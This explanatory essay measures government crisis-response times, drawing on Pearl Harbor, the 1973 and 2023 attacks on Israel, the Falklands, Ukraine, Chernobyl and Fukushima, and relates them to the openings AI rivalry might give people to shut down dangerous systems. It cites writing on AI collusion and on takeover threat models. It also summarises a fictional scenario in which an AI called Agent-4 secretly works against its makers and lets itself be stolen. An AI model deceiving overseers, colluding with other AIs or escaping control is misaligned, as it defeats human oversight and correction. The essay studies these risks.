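# How quickly governments and international bodies respond in acute crises, and what this implies for rivalry among AI systems

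## What a response time measures, and why AI rivalry raises the question

Crisis response is what governments, armed forces, central banks and international organisations do between the start of an emergency and the moment their measures take effect. Its speed varies enormously. A stock exchange can halt trading automatically, while some armed conflicts have gone on for years before the United Nations Security Council made a decision about them. Historians, political scientists and regulators have timed many of these responses, each group using its own rules for when to start and stop the clock.

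Few of them had artificial intelligence in mind, but their figures bear on a question that divides writers on AI safety. Suppose that several AI systems become able to pursue goals of their own, that their goals differ, and that none controls the others. Competition or conflict among such systems is AI rivalry. Some writers expect people to recover from mistakes more easily in that world than if a single AI system dominated, because the rivals would get in each other's way and might want human help. People could then have an opening, a limited period in which they can do something that would have failed earlier and would fail again later, such as shutting down a dangerous system while its competitors have reason to assist.

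Beren Millidge holds a version of this view in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), which he labels highly speculative. He thinks that many AIs of roughly equal power would leave people room to learn from a badly designed one and try again, and that the others could contain a rogue system if enough of them shared human aims and attack were no easier than defence. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge several superintelligent systems safer for humanity than one, though they warn that people could become casualties of a long war between machines. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) favours multiple AIs because no other force could counteract the harm done by a single ruling AI. Among the doubters, Joseph Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that many competing systems can leave people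 permanently without power just as one can. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that AIs clever enough to matter would probably collude. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* adds that powerful rivals can negotiate with each other too quickly for weaker parties to join in.

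Even if the optimists are right that rivalry would create openings, an opening helps only if people can act before it closes. That depends on how long their institutions take to respond, and there are records of this from past crises.

### Four moments and three stages

*Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* (*Journal of European Public Policy*, 2025) divides a response into the time an organisation takes to recognise a crisis, to decide on measures and to implement them, and tests this framework on the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. The same division works for a cabinet, a central bank or an army.

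Four moments mark the boundaries of the three stages. The first is onset, when the harmful event or hostile act begins, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Recognition runs from onset until people with authority to act know that a crisis exists. Decision runs from then until an authorised person or body chooses a measure, and implementation runs from that choice until the measure takes effect. A response time is the time between any two of these moments, so a quoted figure is of very little use unless both are specified.

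An invented case shows how much depends on the choice. At 06:00 on a Monday a chemical starts to leak into a city's water supply. At 18:00 on Tuesday the health director, the official with power to intervene, learns that the patients filling the clinics have all drunk from it. At 22:00 the same evening she orders engineers to close off and flush the pipes and sends for water tankers. At 10:00 on Friday clean water reaches the last district. The same crisis now yields several response times:

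| From | To | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| The director learns of the leak | She gives the order | 4 hours |
| The leak begins | She gives the order | 40 hours |
| The director learns of the leak | The last district has clean water | 64 hours |
| The leak begins | The last district has clean water | 100 hours |

All four are correct, so the director's office could truthfully report four hours while a resident of the last district complained of a hundred.

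Published research has the same difficulty. Heidi Hardt's book *Time to React* studies how quickly international organisations respond to crises. A review in the Global Observatory, *New Book Suggests Rigid Norms Delay Crisis Response Times* (2014), lists among the book's main drawbacks that it covers only the decision phase and leaves out mobilisation, when organisations go from one member state to the next asking for troops and equipment. In the invented city, that would mean counting the director's four hours and ignoring the sixty that followed her order. Starting the count too late can also hide delay. Official notification of the Ebola outbreak came in March 2014, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency in early August (Busby, Grépin and Youde, 2016, *Ebola*). Measuring the delay between those dates leaves out any time the virus had already been spreading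 before March.

The four moments also differ in how well anyone can date them. Decisions are the easiest, because a vote, a signed order or the minutes of a meeting usually carry a date and sometimes an hour. Investigators often have to reconstruct onset afterwards. The end of recognition is harder still, because it depends on what someone knew at the time. It may be unclear, for example, whether a director knew on Monday night, when a doctor left a message with her office, or only on Tuesday evening. Researchers therefore tend to use a recorded event, such as the first report to reach a minister or the first emergency meeting. Officials who expect an inquiry have a motive to prefer a later date, because it lengthens the recognition stage, where they can plead ignorance, and shortens the decision stage, for which they will have to answer.

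Anyone measuring implementation time has to choose when implementation ends. The Global Observatory imagines a battalion of African Union peacekeepers that deploys in record time but is so poorly equipped that some of its soldiers have no rifles. The battalion's response is fast if implementation ends on arrival, but if it ends when the soldiers can protect people, a force that set out later with its equipment may be faster.

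Response time also depends on what is being decided, so *Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* allows for differences in precision and obligation. Governments can usually agree on an appeal for vigilance sooner than on a binding order with a deadline. If a body issues the appeal in the first week and the order in the fifth, it has two decision times, and a comparison with another body is fair only if both times are for the same kind of decision.

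### Time available and time used

Suppose that the chemical does lasting harm to anyone who drinks it for three days. The time available, meaning the period in which a measure could still have worked, was then 72 hours from onset. Recognizing the problem took 36 of those hours. The director gave the order with 32 hours left, but clean water did not reach the last district until 100 hours after onset, which was 28 hours too late. Those 100 hours are the time used. This response would be rated excellent in a study that covered only the decision stage.

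Historical records almost always give the time an institution used, not the time it needed. A committee with a month to decide will often take the month, because it wants better information or because delay does it little harm, so a long response time is weak evidence that it could not have gone faster. A short response time is better evidence of what an institution can do, since it acted that quickly at least once. But conditions may have been unusually good, with a plan already written and the right person within reach, and the next crisis may have neither.

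We don't know how much time there would be to respond to rivalry among AI systems. Nobody has measured such a window, and the closest evidence is guesses about how fast one AI system could outrun the others, which vary widely. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge attributes to Yudkowsky's early work the assumption that a self-improving AI would double its capability within seconds to hours. Millidge leans towards a much slower pace, because training a successor model now commonly takes three to six months and extra chips and electricity take months or years to obtain. If the window lasted hours, only the fastest responses in the historical record would fit, but a year would be enough for much of what parliaments do.

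Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put a comparison of times at the centre of a formal model. It concerns the first AI system able to attack its rivals and the next one to arrive. Let *A* be the time the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack, *D* the time the follower needs to set up a defence, and *L* the follower's lag behind the leader. The leader ends up alone if

*A* < *L* + *D*

and otherwise more than one system survives. With an average lag of 15 units of time, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, the defence is ready after about 18 units, well before the attack, and the model gives a chance of about 0.3 per cent that only one system remains. With a lag of 60 and an attack time of 6, a single survivor is almost certain. The follower has to make up its lag as well as build its defence, so the inequality favours the attacker from the start.

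People do not appear in it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say openly that they set aside the possibility of humans detecting and disabling dangerous systems. An equally simple condition covers the human side of an opening:

recognition + decision + implementation < length of the opening

Recognition time is counted from the start of the opening and includes noticing that the opening exists, which may be harder than noticing that AI systems are in conflict. Adding up the stages can overstate the total response time, because staff sometimes move equipment before the order comes and the stages then overlap. History can help us estimate response times, but the length of an opening remains a guess. The record is therefore most useful for showing the spread of times that institutions have achieved, which can be compared with openings of various lengths.

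### Averages, unfinished cases and missing ones

An average is a poor summary of that spread. Take seven invented decisions that lasted 1, 2, 2, 4, 6, 13 and 700 days. Their average is 104 days, which is far from every one of them. The median, the middle value when the cases are put in order, is 4 days, and the range is 1 to 700. Response times are often lopsided in this way because no decision can take less than zero time, but a few take extremely long. To judge whether a body like this could use an opening of one week, it is better to count the cases that finished within a week, here five out of seven, than to rely on the average, which would suggest that it could not.

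Now suppose the researcher stopped counting before the body reached a decision in the longest case. That case is right-censored, meaning the researcher knows only that the wait lasted at least 700 days. Leaving it out lowers the average to less than five days and makes the body look fast. Entering it as a finished case of 700 days understates the wait by an unknown amount. The median stays at 4 days as long as the case remains in the list, because a wait of at least 700 days falls above the middle however long it turns out to be. If most of the cases were unfinished, the researcher might be able to report only that the median exceeded some minimum.

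Medical researchers face this problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and their methods for comparing hazards also suit waiting times in politics. The hazard at any moment is the rate at which an event happens among the cases still waiting for it. Despite the name, the event can be a welcome one, such as a decision to send aid. A hazard ratio divides the hazard in one group of cases by the hazard in another. If 5 per cent of the undecided crises in one region get a decision each day, compared with 10 per cent in another, the hazard ratio is 0.5. Half of the crises have a decision by the seventh day in the quicker region and by the fourteenth day in the slower one.

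The ratio alone does not determine those dates. Rates of 5 and 10 per cent a year would also give a ratio of 0.5, with waits of about fourteen and seven years. A study that reports only hazard ratios can therefore show which crises had longer waits, but not whether any response would have come within an opening of a given length. Many studies also assume that the ratio stays constant throughout the wait, which may not hold for crises that get a burst of attention in their first days and little afterwards.

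Researchers usually find crises through written records, such as an alarm, a summons to a meeting or a resolution. Crises in which the harm ran its course or the danger passed by itself before anyone noticed are therefore missing from most records. Recognizing these crises would have taken longer than they lasted, so leaving them out probably makes recognition look faster than it is.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario, contains a case of this sort. In early October 2027, Agent-4, an American AI system that is secretly working against its makers, lets Chinese hackers steal a full copy of it. On 10 October a whistleblower leaks a memo about Agent-4's hidden aims to a newspaper, and later that month the president orders the company to shut down every running copy. The government takes at most three weeks to respond to the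 leak, including a week of testing. Its response time to the theft can't be measured, because in early November it still doesn't know the theft happened. The scenario is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how fast real governments would move, but it shows how a historian working from the American files of that autumn would record a response of under three weeks and miss the theft.

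## From intelligence warning to political action before surprise attacks

A government that fears an attack can start to respond before it begins. Its warning time runs from the first usable sign of the attack to the attack itself, and several people have to do their work in that time. In the chain that Thomas Mahnken describes, and that *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* discusses, the enemy first does something that an intelligence service either picks up or misses. Analysts then process and judge what the service has collected. A warning reaches people with the authority to act on it only after that.

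People who receive a warning can fail to act for two reasons. They may not believe it, or they may believe it but hold back because acting is expensive or might provoke the attack they fear. The two failures look the same from outside, but better evidence helps only a government that doubts the warning. A government that believes it but hesitates needs a cheaper or less conspicuous measure. People facing an opening created by AI rivalry could fail in the same two ways, by doubting that the opening exists or by fearing the consequences of using it.

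### Signals and noise

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the classic study of why warnings go unheeded, examines the Japanese attack on the American fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941. Wohlstetter used "signals" for indications that pointed to the real attack and "noise" for the mass of irrelevant or misleading ones around them. According to the publisher's summary, Stanford University Press' *Pearl Harbor*, Washington could predict most of Japan's diplomatic moves and military deployments. But the evidence was scattered among several agencies, and other signals pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Bureaucracy slowed some reports and secrecy stopped others. The Wall Street Journal, in an article excerpted in History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, noted that earlier indications of an attack had acted like false alarms and made the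 United States less alert.

A little arithmetic shows why even a good signal may deserve little belief. Imagine a border where an attack comes in one week out of 500. A certain sign, perhaps unusual radio traffic, appears in 90 per cent of the weeks that end in an attack and in 10 per cent of quiet weeks. When the sign appears, the probability of an attack is

(0.002 × 0.9) / (0.002 × 0.9 + 0.998 × 0.1) ≈ 0.018

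or less than 2 per cent, because quiet weeks are so much more common. A second sign of the same quality raises the figure to 14 per cent and a third to 59 per cent, but only if the signs are independent of each other. If a military exercise would produce all three at once, the second and third add almost nothing. An officer who puts a cluster of signs down to an exercise may therefore be reasoning quite well and still be wrong.

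### The price of acting

In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote of people's inability to rise to the occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", by which time, he thought, it is usually too late (SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces the line). They wait partly because acting costs something. Calling up reservists empties workplaces, and a visible alert can betray a spy or frighten the other side into striking first. Let *p* be the probability of attack, *L* the loss that acting in time would prevent, and *C* the cost of acting. Weighing only these, a government should act when

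*p* × *L* > *C*

If an attack would cost a government fifty times as much as an alert, it should act as soon as the probability of attack passes 2 per cent, even though about 49 in 50 alerts at that level will prove unnecessary. Leaders who wait for near-certainty are acting as if an alert cost almost as much as an attack.

Analysts face a similar choice one step earlier. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* mathematically models an analyst who has seen some signals and must either alert the decision-maker she reports to or wait until she knows more, and applies the model to Pearl Harbor. In the model, the best time to warn depends on the signals, how fast the crisis is moving and what the decision-maker would want.

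In *Surprise Attack*, Betts examines Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts. He argues that the attacks came as surprises mainly because political leaders disbelieved their intelligence services' warnings. If he is right, getting leaders to respond to the intelligence they already had would have helped more than collecting more of it.

Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, disagrees with part of this. He compares attacks that succeeded with attacks that the authorities prevented, and finds that prevention required both precise, tactical-level intelligence and decision-makers willing to listen. Leaders often ask for strategic warning, a general judgement that an adversary is becoming dangerous, but Dahl finds it usually too vague to create urgency. A reviewer for Air University Press notes that he rejects the common view that Washington had enough intelligence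 before Pearl Harbor and misread it. Dahl thinks Washington lacked tactical intelligence and also responded poorly to the intelligence it had.

### Israel, October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 14:00 on Saturday 6 October 1973. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan had told Golda Meir, the Israeli prime minister, that Syrian forces were in position to attack. Both armies kept massing. Meir and a few ministers met on 3 October and heard that war was unlikely. On the night of 4 October the families of Soviet advisers began leaving Egypt and Syria in a hurry. Israeli military intelligence assumed that Egypt would not fight without aircraft able to strike deep into Israel and that Syria would not fight without Egypt, so it explained the Egyptian build-up as an exercise. On 5 October the army put its standing forces on high alert but did not call up the reserves, on which the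 country's defence depended.

That night in London, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, met its best Egyptian source, Ashraf Marwan, an adviser to the Egyptian president. Marwan's warning that war would begin towards sunset the next day reached Meir shortly before 04:00. She met her defence minister and chief of staff at about 08:00 and approved a large call-up soon after 09:00 (accounts of that morning differ by some minutes). She refused to approve a pre-emptive air strike, fearing that the United States would not help a country that had fired first. The attack came about four hours before the time Marwan had given, when the reserves had been assembling for about five hours instead of the roughly two days that Israeli plans had assumed.

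The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry led by Supreme Court president Shimon Agranat, published its first findings in April 1974. It blamed the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, for promising the army enough warning for an orderly call-up when he had no basis for the promise. Ilnai (2026) reports in *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7*, an Israel Hayom investigation, that the commission also faulted Zeira for not switching on the "special means" that Israel had in Egypt. He feared that using them would lead the Egyptians to find them. The commission answered that such sources lose all value if concern for their survival prevents their use when they are needed.

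For eleven days, the government failed to act mainly because its leaders did not believe the warnings. Once a trusted source had named the day, the government took about five hours to act, which is consistent with Dahl's argument. But a message precise enough to convince the leadership came too late for the reserves to be ready.

### The Falklands, March and April 1982

Distance made the same problem far worse for Britain in the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic that Argentina claims. The report of Lord Franks's committee, hosted by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, reconstructs the British side day by day. On 1 March 1982, after talks in New York, the Argentine foreign ministry issued a threatening communiqué. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher wrote "we must make contingency plans" on a telegram of 3 March about the hostile Argentine press. Her office passed this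 on five days later and got no prompt reply. On 8 March she also asked the defence secretary how quickly ships could reach the islands, and his ministry took four days to reply that a frigate would need about 20 days. Officials expected the cabinet's Defence Committee to discuss the dispute on 16 March, but the foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, was waiting for Argentina to respond to a message he had not yet sent, and the meeting did not take place.

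On 19 March an Argentine party landed without permission on South Georgia, an island administered from the Falklands. London heard the next day, and shortly before midnight the navy ordered the patrol ship HMS Endurance to sail there. On 24 March the British defence attaché in Buenos Aires warned that removing the party by force could lead to an occupation of the Falklands. A report the next day said that Argentine warships had put to sea to stop Endurance. On the morning of 29 March, Thatcher and Carrington decided to send a nuclear-powered submarine, which would arrive by 13 April. The Franks Report judged that there was a case for sending it at the end of the previous week and that the Ministry of Defence should have reacted faster.

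On 31 March, intelligence arrived that Argentina had set a time for action early on 2 April. The defence secretary heard this in the early evening and went straight to Thatcher. Just before 21:00 she asked President Reagan to intervene, and the head of the navy left their meeting with instructions to prepare a task force. Argentine troops landed on 2 April, and at 19:30 that day the cabinet agreed that the force should sail.

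Before 31 March, Britain again failed to act mostly because the government did not believe an invasion was imminent. Foreign Office officials expected Argentina to escalate in an orderly way, first cutting the islands' air and sea services and taking the dispute to the United Nations. Thatcher told Franks that she "never, never expected" a head-on invasion (BBC's *Falklands invasion 'surprised' Thatcher*). Ministers also feared provoking Argentina, but this fear held them back because they thought an invasion unlikely. On 30 March Carrington and a junior defence minister advised her that Britain could not hide the preparation of a large force, which would be highly provocative unless Argentina was about to invade, and they saw no sign that it was.

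But believing the warning on 31 March could not have saved the islands, since submarines needed about two weeks to get there and surface ships about three. The committee reckoned that 5 March was roughly the last day a deterrent force could have sailed in time. The Argentine junta probably gave the order to invade no earlier than 31 March, 26 days later, so no spy could have reported the decision early enough. To deter the invasion, Britain would have had to act on the kind of general, strategic warning that Dahl finds leaders seldom act on.

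### Israel, the night of 6 to 7 October 2023

Hamas, the armed movement that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel at 06:29 on 7 October 2023. The Jerusalem Post has reconstructed the preceding night. At 21:00 Yaron Finkelman, head of the army's Southern Command, learned that Hamas operatives were activating Israeli SIM cards. Around midnight he and his intelligence chief considered three explanations: an undefined but not very serious attack, a drill, or a raid at a few points by at most dozens of fighters. They scheduled a full assessment for 10:00 the next morning, and at 02:30 Finkelman brought it forward to 03:00. According to the Shin Bet's own findings, reported by Michigan Public (2025), the domestic security service alerted the other security branches and the prime minister's National Security Council at 03:03 that the signs might point to offensive activity.

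By Ilnai's account, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, first heard of the SIM cards at 03:20 and held a call with his commanders from 03:30 until about 04:00. The Jerusalem Post reports that he was woken before 03:00 and that the call was at 04:00. While he waited for the call, he wrote himself a note that began "Do not think this is nothing". He was worried about a landing from the sea and a tunnel, and he ordered small reinforcements at both places and an extra drone. He did not imagine a mass invasion. Nobody woke the prime minister or the defence minister.

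The most influential instruction was to keep a low profile. Commanders feared that Hamas would realise Israel was tracking the SIM cards, or would mistake Israeli preparations for an attack and respond. Israel National News, citing a military investigation, reports that the head of operations again stressed protecting sources in a directive at 04:30. Several orders had no effect. Halevi wanted one aircraft moved closer to Gaza, but it took off for its new base at around 08:00, an hour and a half into the attack. The Shin Bet did send about a dozen of its officers to the border, and Hamas killed many of them.

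The military published its inquiry into that night in February 2025. According to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, officers received at least five warning signs and found a plausible explanation for each, usually that something similar had happened before. They had reassuring signs as well. The investigators found "a rigid mindset", in which nobody declared the situation urgent, but no negligence. They also concluded that the army could have raised its readiness without exposing its sources.

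Both failures occurred that night. The commanders did not believe a large invasion was coming. They took the threat of a small raid seriously enough to discuss it for hours, but held back visible measures to protect their sources and avoid a miscalculation. A former officer told Ilnai that Halevi had really used secrecy to keep control of his subordinates. That is one anonymous opinion about his motive, but the orders themselves show that commanders restricted what their troops could do.

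### Ukraine, November 2021 to February 2022

Few governments have had a longer or more public warning of an invasion than Ukraine's. On 2 November 2021, as Russian troops gathered near the border, the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, met President Volodymyr Zelensky in Glasgow and told him that the United States was concerned about an invasion. The director of the CIA went to Moscow the same week to warn the Kremlin. In early December American officials told the press that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, and on 7 December President Biden spoke to Vladimir Putin by video link. On 2 February 2022 Biden ordered about 3,000 American troops to eastern Europe and Germany. He had already ruled out sending any to fight in Ukraine. His national security adviser said on 11 February that an invasion could begin at any time, and on 18 February Biden said he was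 convinced that Putin had decided to invade.

On 28 January, Zelensky complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy. He announced a call-up of reservists on 22 February, parliament approved a state of emergency on the 23rd, and Russia attacked before dawn on the 24th. General mobilisation followed that day. Ukraine's commanders had moved some units and aircraft shortly before the attack, so the dates of the decrees make the military response look slower than it was.

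Washington believed its warning and acted on it with publicity, weapons and threats of sanctions, but these did not stop Putin. It is hard to tell whether Kyiv disbelieved the warning or believed it and failed to act. Zelensky's public remarks suggest he doubted a full invasion was coming, but he might have said the same if he had expected one, because open preparation would have driven away investors and perhaps given Moscow a pretext. The dates come from public statements and decrees, which show what officials were willing to announce, not what they privately thought.

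### The intervals side by side

The table uses two starting points for the Falklands and for Ukraine, an early sign and a late one.

| Starting point | Warning time | Until leaders met | Until they ordered forces to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973: Marwan's message reaches Meir | about 10 hours | about 4 hours | about 5 hours |
| 1982: telegram of 3 March | 30 days | 29 days (Defence Committee) | 26 days (first submarine) |
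| 1982: intelligence of 31 March | about a day and a half | under 3 hours | about 2 days (task force to sail) |
| 2023: SIM cards reported at 21:00 | 9 hours 29 minutes | 6.5 to 7 hours (generals only) | 6.5 to 7 hours (small reinforcements) |
| 2022: Blinken tells Zelensky | 114 days | same day | 112 days (reservists) |
| 2022: American statement of 11 February | 13 days | already in contact | 11 days (reservists) |

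The 2023 warning could be dated a day earlier, since the Shin Bet says the first of the 45 SIM cards was activated on the evening of 5 October. It could also be dated about three weeks earlier, when the army's Gaza Division compiled a document warning of an attack in which Hamas would take at least 200 captives (JNS's *IDF was aware of unusual Hamas activity hours before Oct 7 attack*).

When a warning gave a day and an hour, in 1973 and on 31 March 1982, national leaders met within about four hours. Decisions on vaguer warnings took days or weeks. This fits Dahl's finding, but all four attacks went ahead, so the table doesn't cover warnings that prevented one. The American warnings of February 2022 were also fairly specific but did not produce an early call-up in Kyiv, which suggests that willingness to listen matters separately from how specific a warning is. Sorting each case into success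 or failure is also too simple. Ikani's *Beyond the Binary* places warning outcomes on a spectrum, and Israel's half-measures of 2023 belong somewhere in its lower part.

### Hindsight and false alarms

Most of these timelines come from people who already knew the attack had happened. They could pick out the reports that pointed to it and pass over the others, so the warning looks clearer than it did to the people who received it. Wohlstetter wrote her book partly to correct this illusion about Pearl Harbor.

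An Israeli inquiry into the October 7 attack, published in February 2025, listed five warning signs. The Jerusalem Post later reported that a General Staff investigation had found many more, including emoji messages that summoned Hamas fighters to their meeting points. But that investigation drew partly on intelligence that soldiers collected during the war, which no officer could have seen before the attack. A review committee concluded that the surprise did not result from a lack of intelligence (Israel National News). Yet the army's signals unit had stopped listening to Hamas's field operatives well before the war (Ynetnews, *Hamas used emoji code ahead of Oct. 7 attack, report reveals*). Israel probably had plenty of intelligence about what Hamas wanted to do but very little about when it would act.

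Hindsight does not always make investigators harsher. The Franks committee also knew the outcome, yet it decided that nobody could have foreseen the invasion of 2 April. It relied partly on the testimony of ministers and officials, who all said they had not expected the invasion, and some of whom had reason to say so. The former prime minister James Callaghan accused the committee of whitewash. Records made at the time are safer evidence, such as Thatcher's note on the telegram, the attaché's warning of 24 March and the logged times of calls. The American warnings about Ukraine are the safest of all, because officials published them before anyone knew whether they were right.

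Much less is known about false alarms. To judge whether the commanders of 2023 should have raised the alert, we would need to know how many earlier nights had brought similar signs but no attack. Intelligence officers told them this had happened many times, but the published accounts give no count. If there had been 19 such nights, acting on the signs every time would have meant 19 needless alerts for one useful one. That might be worthwhile if each alert caused little disruption, but not if each meant a national mobilisation. Inquiries begin with a disaster, so they rarely examine the nights when similar signs came to nothing.

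Some individual false alarms are on record. Israel raised its readiness in the spring of 1973 after warnings of war, and when none came, the sceptics in military intelligence gained credibility. Russian troops massed near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, and Moscow then announced that they were withdrawing. In February 2022 the press reported the 16th as a possible date for the invasion, but the invasion did not begin that day. Britain secretly sent two frigates and a submarine to the South Atlantic in November 1977, when its intelligence assessors saw a high risk that Argentina would use force if talks failed, and no attack came. Franks found no evidence that Argentina had known about the ships, so they probably did not deter an attack. If Argentina had known, they might have deterred one, and the outcome would have looked the same.

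Some apparent false alarms may also have been accurate warnings of attacks that the enemy then called off or postponed. The Shin Bet discounted the activation of the 45 SIM cards in October 2023 because Hamas had activated a similar number in the same period a year earlier. Ynetnews reports that Hamas had originally planned its invasion for the Jewish High Holidays of 2022 and postponed it to improve the readiness of its elite force. It is unclear whether the earlier activation was part of that plan. If it was, the precedent that reassured Israeli officers in 2023 was an earlier sign of the same attack.

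## How news reached the people in charge: Chernobyl, Fukushima and the hijackings of 11 September 2001

The people who first see a crisis are rarely the people who can deal with it. Leaders may disbelieve a warning of a surprise attack because nothing has happened yet. In these three cases the harm had already started, but someone still had to get an accurate account of it to a person with the power to act. The same would probably be true of AI rivalry. Engineers or security staff are likely to be the first to notice that AI systems have turned on each other, while the power to shut one down may lie with a chief executive or a president several levels above them. By the time that person understood what was happening, much of the time available to act could be gone.

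Official investigators could closely work out the timing of the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents and the hijackings of 11 September 2001 because they had control-room logs, radar data and recorded telephone calls.

### Chernobyl, April and May 1986

Early on Saturday 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine were running a test on reactor 4. At 01:23:40 they pressed the button that should have shut the reactor down, and a few seconds later it exploded. Imanaka (2008), in *Multi-side Approach to the Realities of the Chernobyl NPP Accident*, takes this sequence from a reinvestigation that the Soviet parliament requested. Officials in Moscow were at first unsure when the explosion had happened, and put it at 01:21, 01:30 or about 02:00.

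The table counts from 01:23 Moscow time. Its early entries are based on Imanaka and on Vorotnikov (1995), *From the Diary of Vitaly I Vorotnikov*, translated by the National Security Archive. Vorotnikov was a member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. The time of the call to Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, comes from a journalistic account, Zerkalo's *The Two Realities*. The evacuation times come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

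| Date and time | Event | Time since the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April, 03:00 | First report reaches a Party official in Moscow | about 1 h 40 min |
| 26 April, about 05:00 | Gorbachev receives a call | about 3 h 40 min |
| 26 April, 09:00 | First experts fly out of Moscow | 7 h 37 min |
| 26 April, 16:00 | Members of the government commission leave | 14 h 37 min |
| 26 April, evening or late night | The commission's chairman, Boris Shcherbina, arrives | roughly 17 to 23 h |
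| 27 April, 14:00 | Evacuation of the town of Pripyat begins | 36 h 37 min |
| 27 April, 17:00 | Evacuation ends | 39 h 37 min |
| 28 April, morning | Staff at a Swedish nuclear plant detect the fallout | a little over 2 days |
| 28 April, about 21:00 | First Soviet announcement | about 2 days 20 h |
| 14 May | Gorbachev speaks on television | 18 days |

The news reached Moscow quickly, but it was wrong. The station's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, reported that the fire was out and that the reactor was apparently undamaged. Vladimir Dolgikh, the Party secretary responsible for heavy industry, passed this on at once to Gorbachev and to the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov. The same day the energy ministry sent the Party leadership an urgent report, *Concerning the accident at unit Nº 4 of the Chernobyl AEhS* (Makukhin, 1986), which added that staff were taking steps to cool the core and that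 health officials saw no need to evacuate the town.

Moscow took about a day to learn that the Chernobyl reactor was damaged and that radioactivity was rising sharply, according to Vorotnikov. The National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986) records Ryzhkov telling the Politburo on 28 April that Saturday's information had been "more or less calm" until Shcherbina and the energy minister reached the site. Dolgikh told the same meeting that reactor 4 was lost, and the next morning he called the situation catastrophic, according to *Politburo Session Notes from the Diary of Vitaly I Vorotnikov*.

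Poor instruments explain part of this. The working radiation meters at the plant could measure no more than 1,000 microroentgens an hour, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, reported that ceiling as if it were the radiation level (Geist 2014, *Political Fallout*). The true level was about 10,000 times higher. Staff also found a dosimeter with a much wider range, but it went off the scale and broke. A reading at the top of a meter's scale is only a minimum, and officials who treat it as the actual level will underestimate the danger.

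The people of Pripyat, a town of 45,000 to 50,000 built for the station's workers, had no warning all Saturday, and the instruments do not explain why. Imanaka describes residents shopping, celebrating a wedding and sunbathing on a rooftop as they watched the smoking reactor. Soviet rules required officials to warn the public at 0.05 milliroentgens an hour. Street readings in Pripyat that day were already in the tens of milliroentgens an hour, and on the 27th they reached the hundreds. The journalist Vladimir Gubarev wrote to the Party leadership that the radiation in the town had been clear within an hour, but that local officials could do nothing without orders from Moscow (letter summarised in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl*, 2019). Gubarev was writing after the event and may have overstated how quickly the radiation was clear, but Geist's archival work supports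 the rest of his complaint. Civil defence officers pressed for a prompt warning and evacuation, while the Party and the KGB worried more about their own legitimacy.

Soviet officials argued that the radiation in Pripyat on 26 April did not yet require an evacuation, and a 1989 book for propagandists repeated the argument. It has some basis, since the wind carried the first and worst plume past the town, and the IAEA reports that the commission acted on predictions that exposure might exceed the official limit. But the argument covers only evacuation, and officials could easily have told people to stay indoors and close their windows.

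The length of the decision stage is uncertain because sources disagree on when it ended. According to Imanaka, Shcherbina decided on the evacuation after a long discussion on the night of the 26th. Geist calls it a common error to date the final decision to that evening, and Vorotnikov's diary dates it to the 27th. Either way, the evacuation began less than a day after Shcherbina arrived, so most of the 36 hours had passed before the man who could order it had seen the situation for himself.

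Secrecy delayed the public announcement for longer. On the morning of 28 April, staff at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected radioactive contamination that had not come from their own reactors. That evening Soviet television read out a brief notice. BTA, the Bulgarian news agency, writes that the Soviet Union released information only as a last resort. The Politburo record is slightly more favourable to the leadership. In it, Gorbachev wanted a statement quickly, several colleagues agreed, and nobody mentioned Sweden. But they had known of an explosion for two days, and concealment was already failing when they decided to publish. The cloud had reached Vilnius the day before, and one of them argued that the Americans would notice it anyway.

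Even then they told the public little. At a press conference on 6 May, officials put the radiation near the reactor at about 15 milliroentgens an hour, far below what staff had measured there. Two days later a Party circular assured propagandists that the authorities were informing the population promptly and fully. It also told them to destroy the circular after reading it.

### Fukushima, 11 and 12 March 2011

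The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which operated Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, reported the trouble there much faster. At 14:46 on 11 March 2011 a huge earthquake struck off the coast, and the station's three operating reactors shut down automatically. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the station and knocked out the emergency generators powering the cooling systems.

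| Date and time | Event | Time since the earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March, 15:42 | TEPCO reports the loss of all alternating-current power | 56 min |
| 11 March, 16:45 | TEPCO reports that it cannot confirm emergency cooling of reactors 1 and 2 | 1 h 59 min |
| 11 March, 19:03 | The government declares a nuclear emergency | 4 h 17 min |
| 11 March, 20:50 | Fukushima Prefecture orders evacuation within 2 km | 6 h 4 min |
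| 11 March, 21:23 | The prime minister orders evacuation within 3 km | 6 h 37 min |
| 12 March, 05:44 | The zone widens to 10 km | 14 h 58 min |
| 12 March, 15:36 | Hydrogen explodes at reactor 1 | 24 h 50 min |
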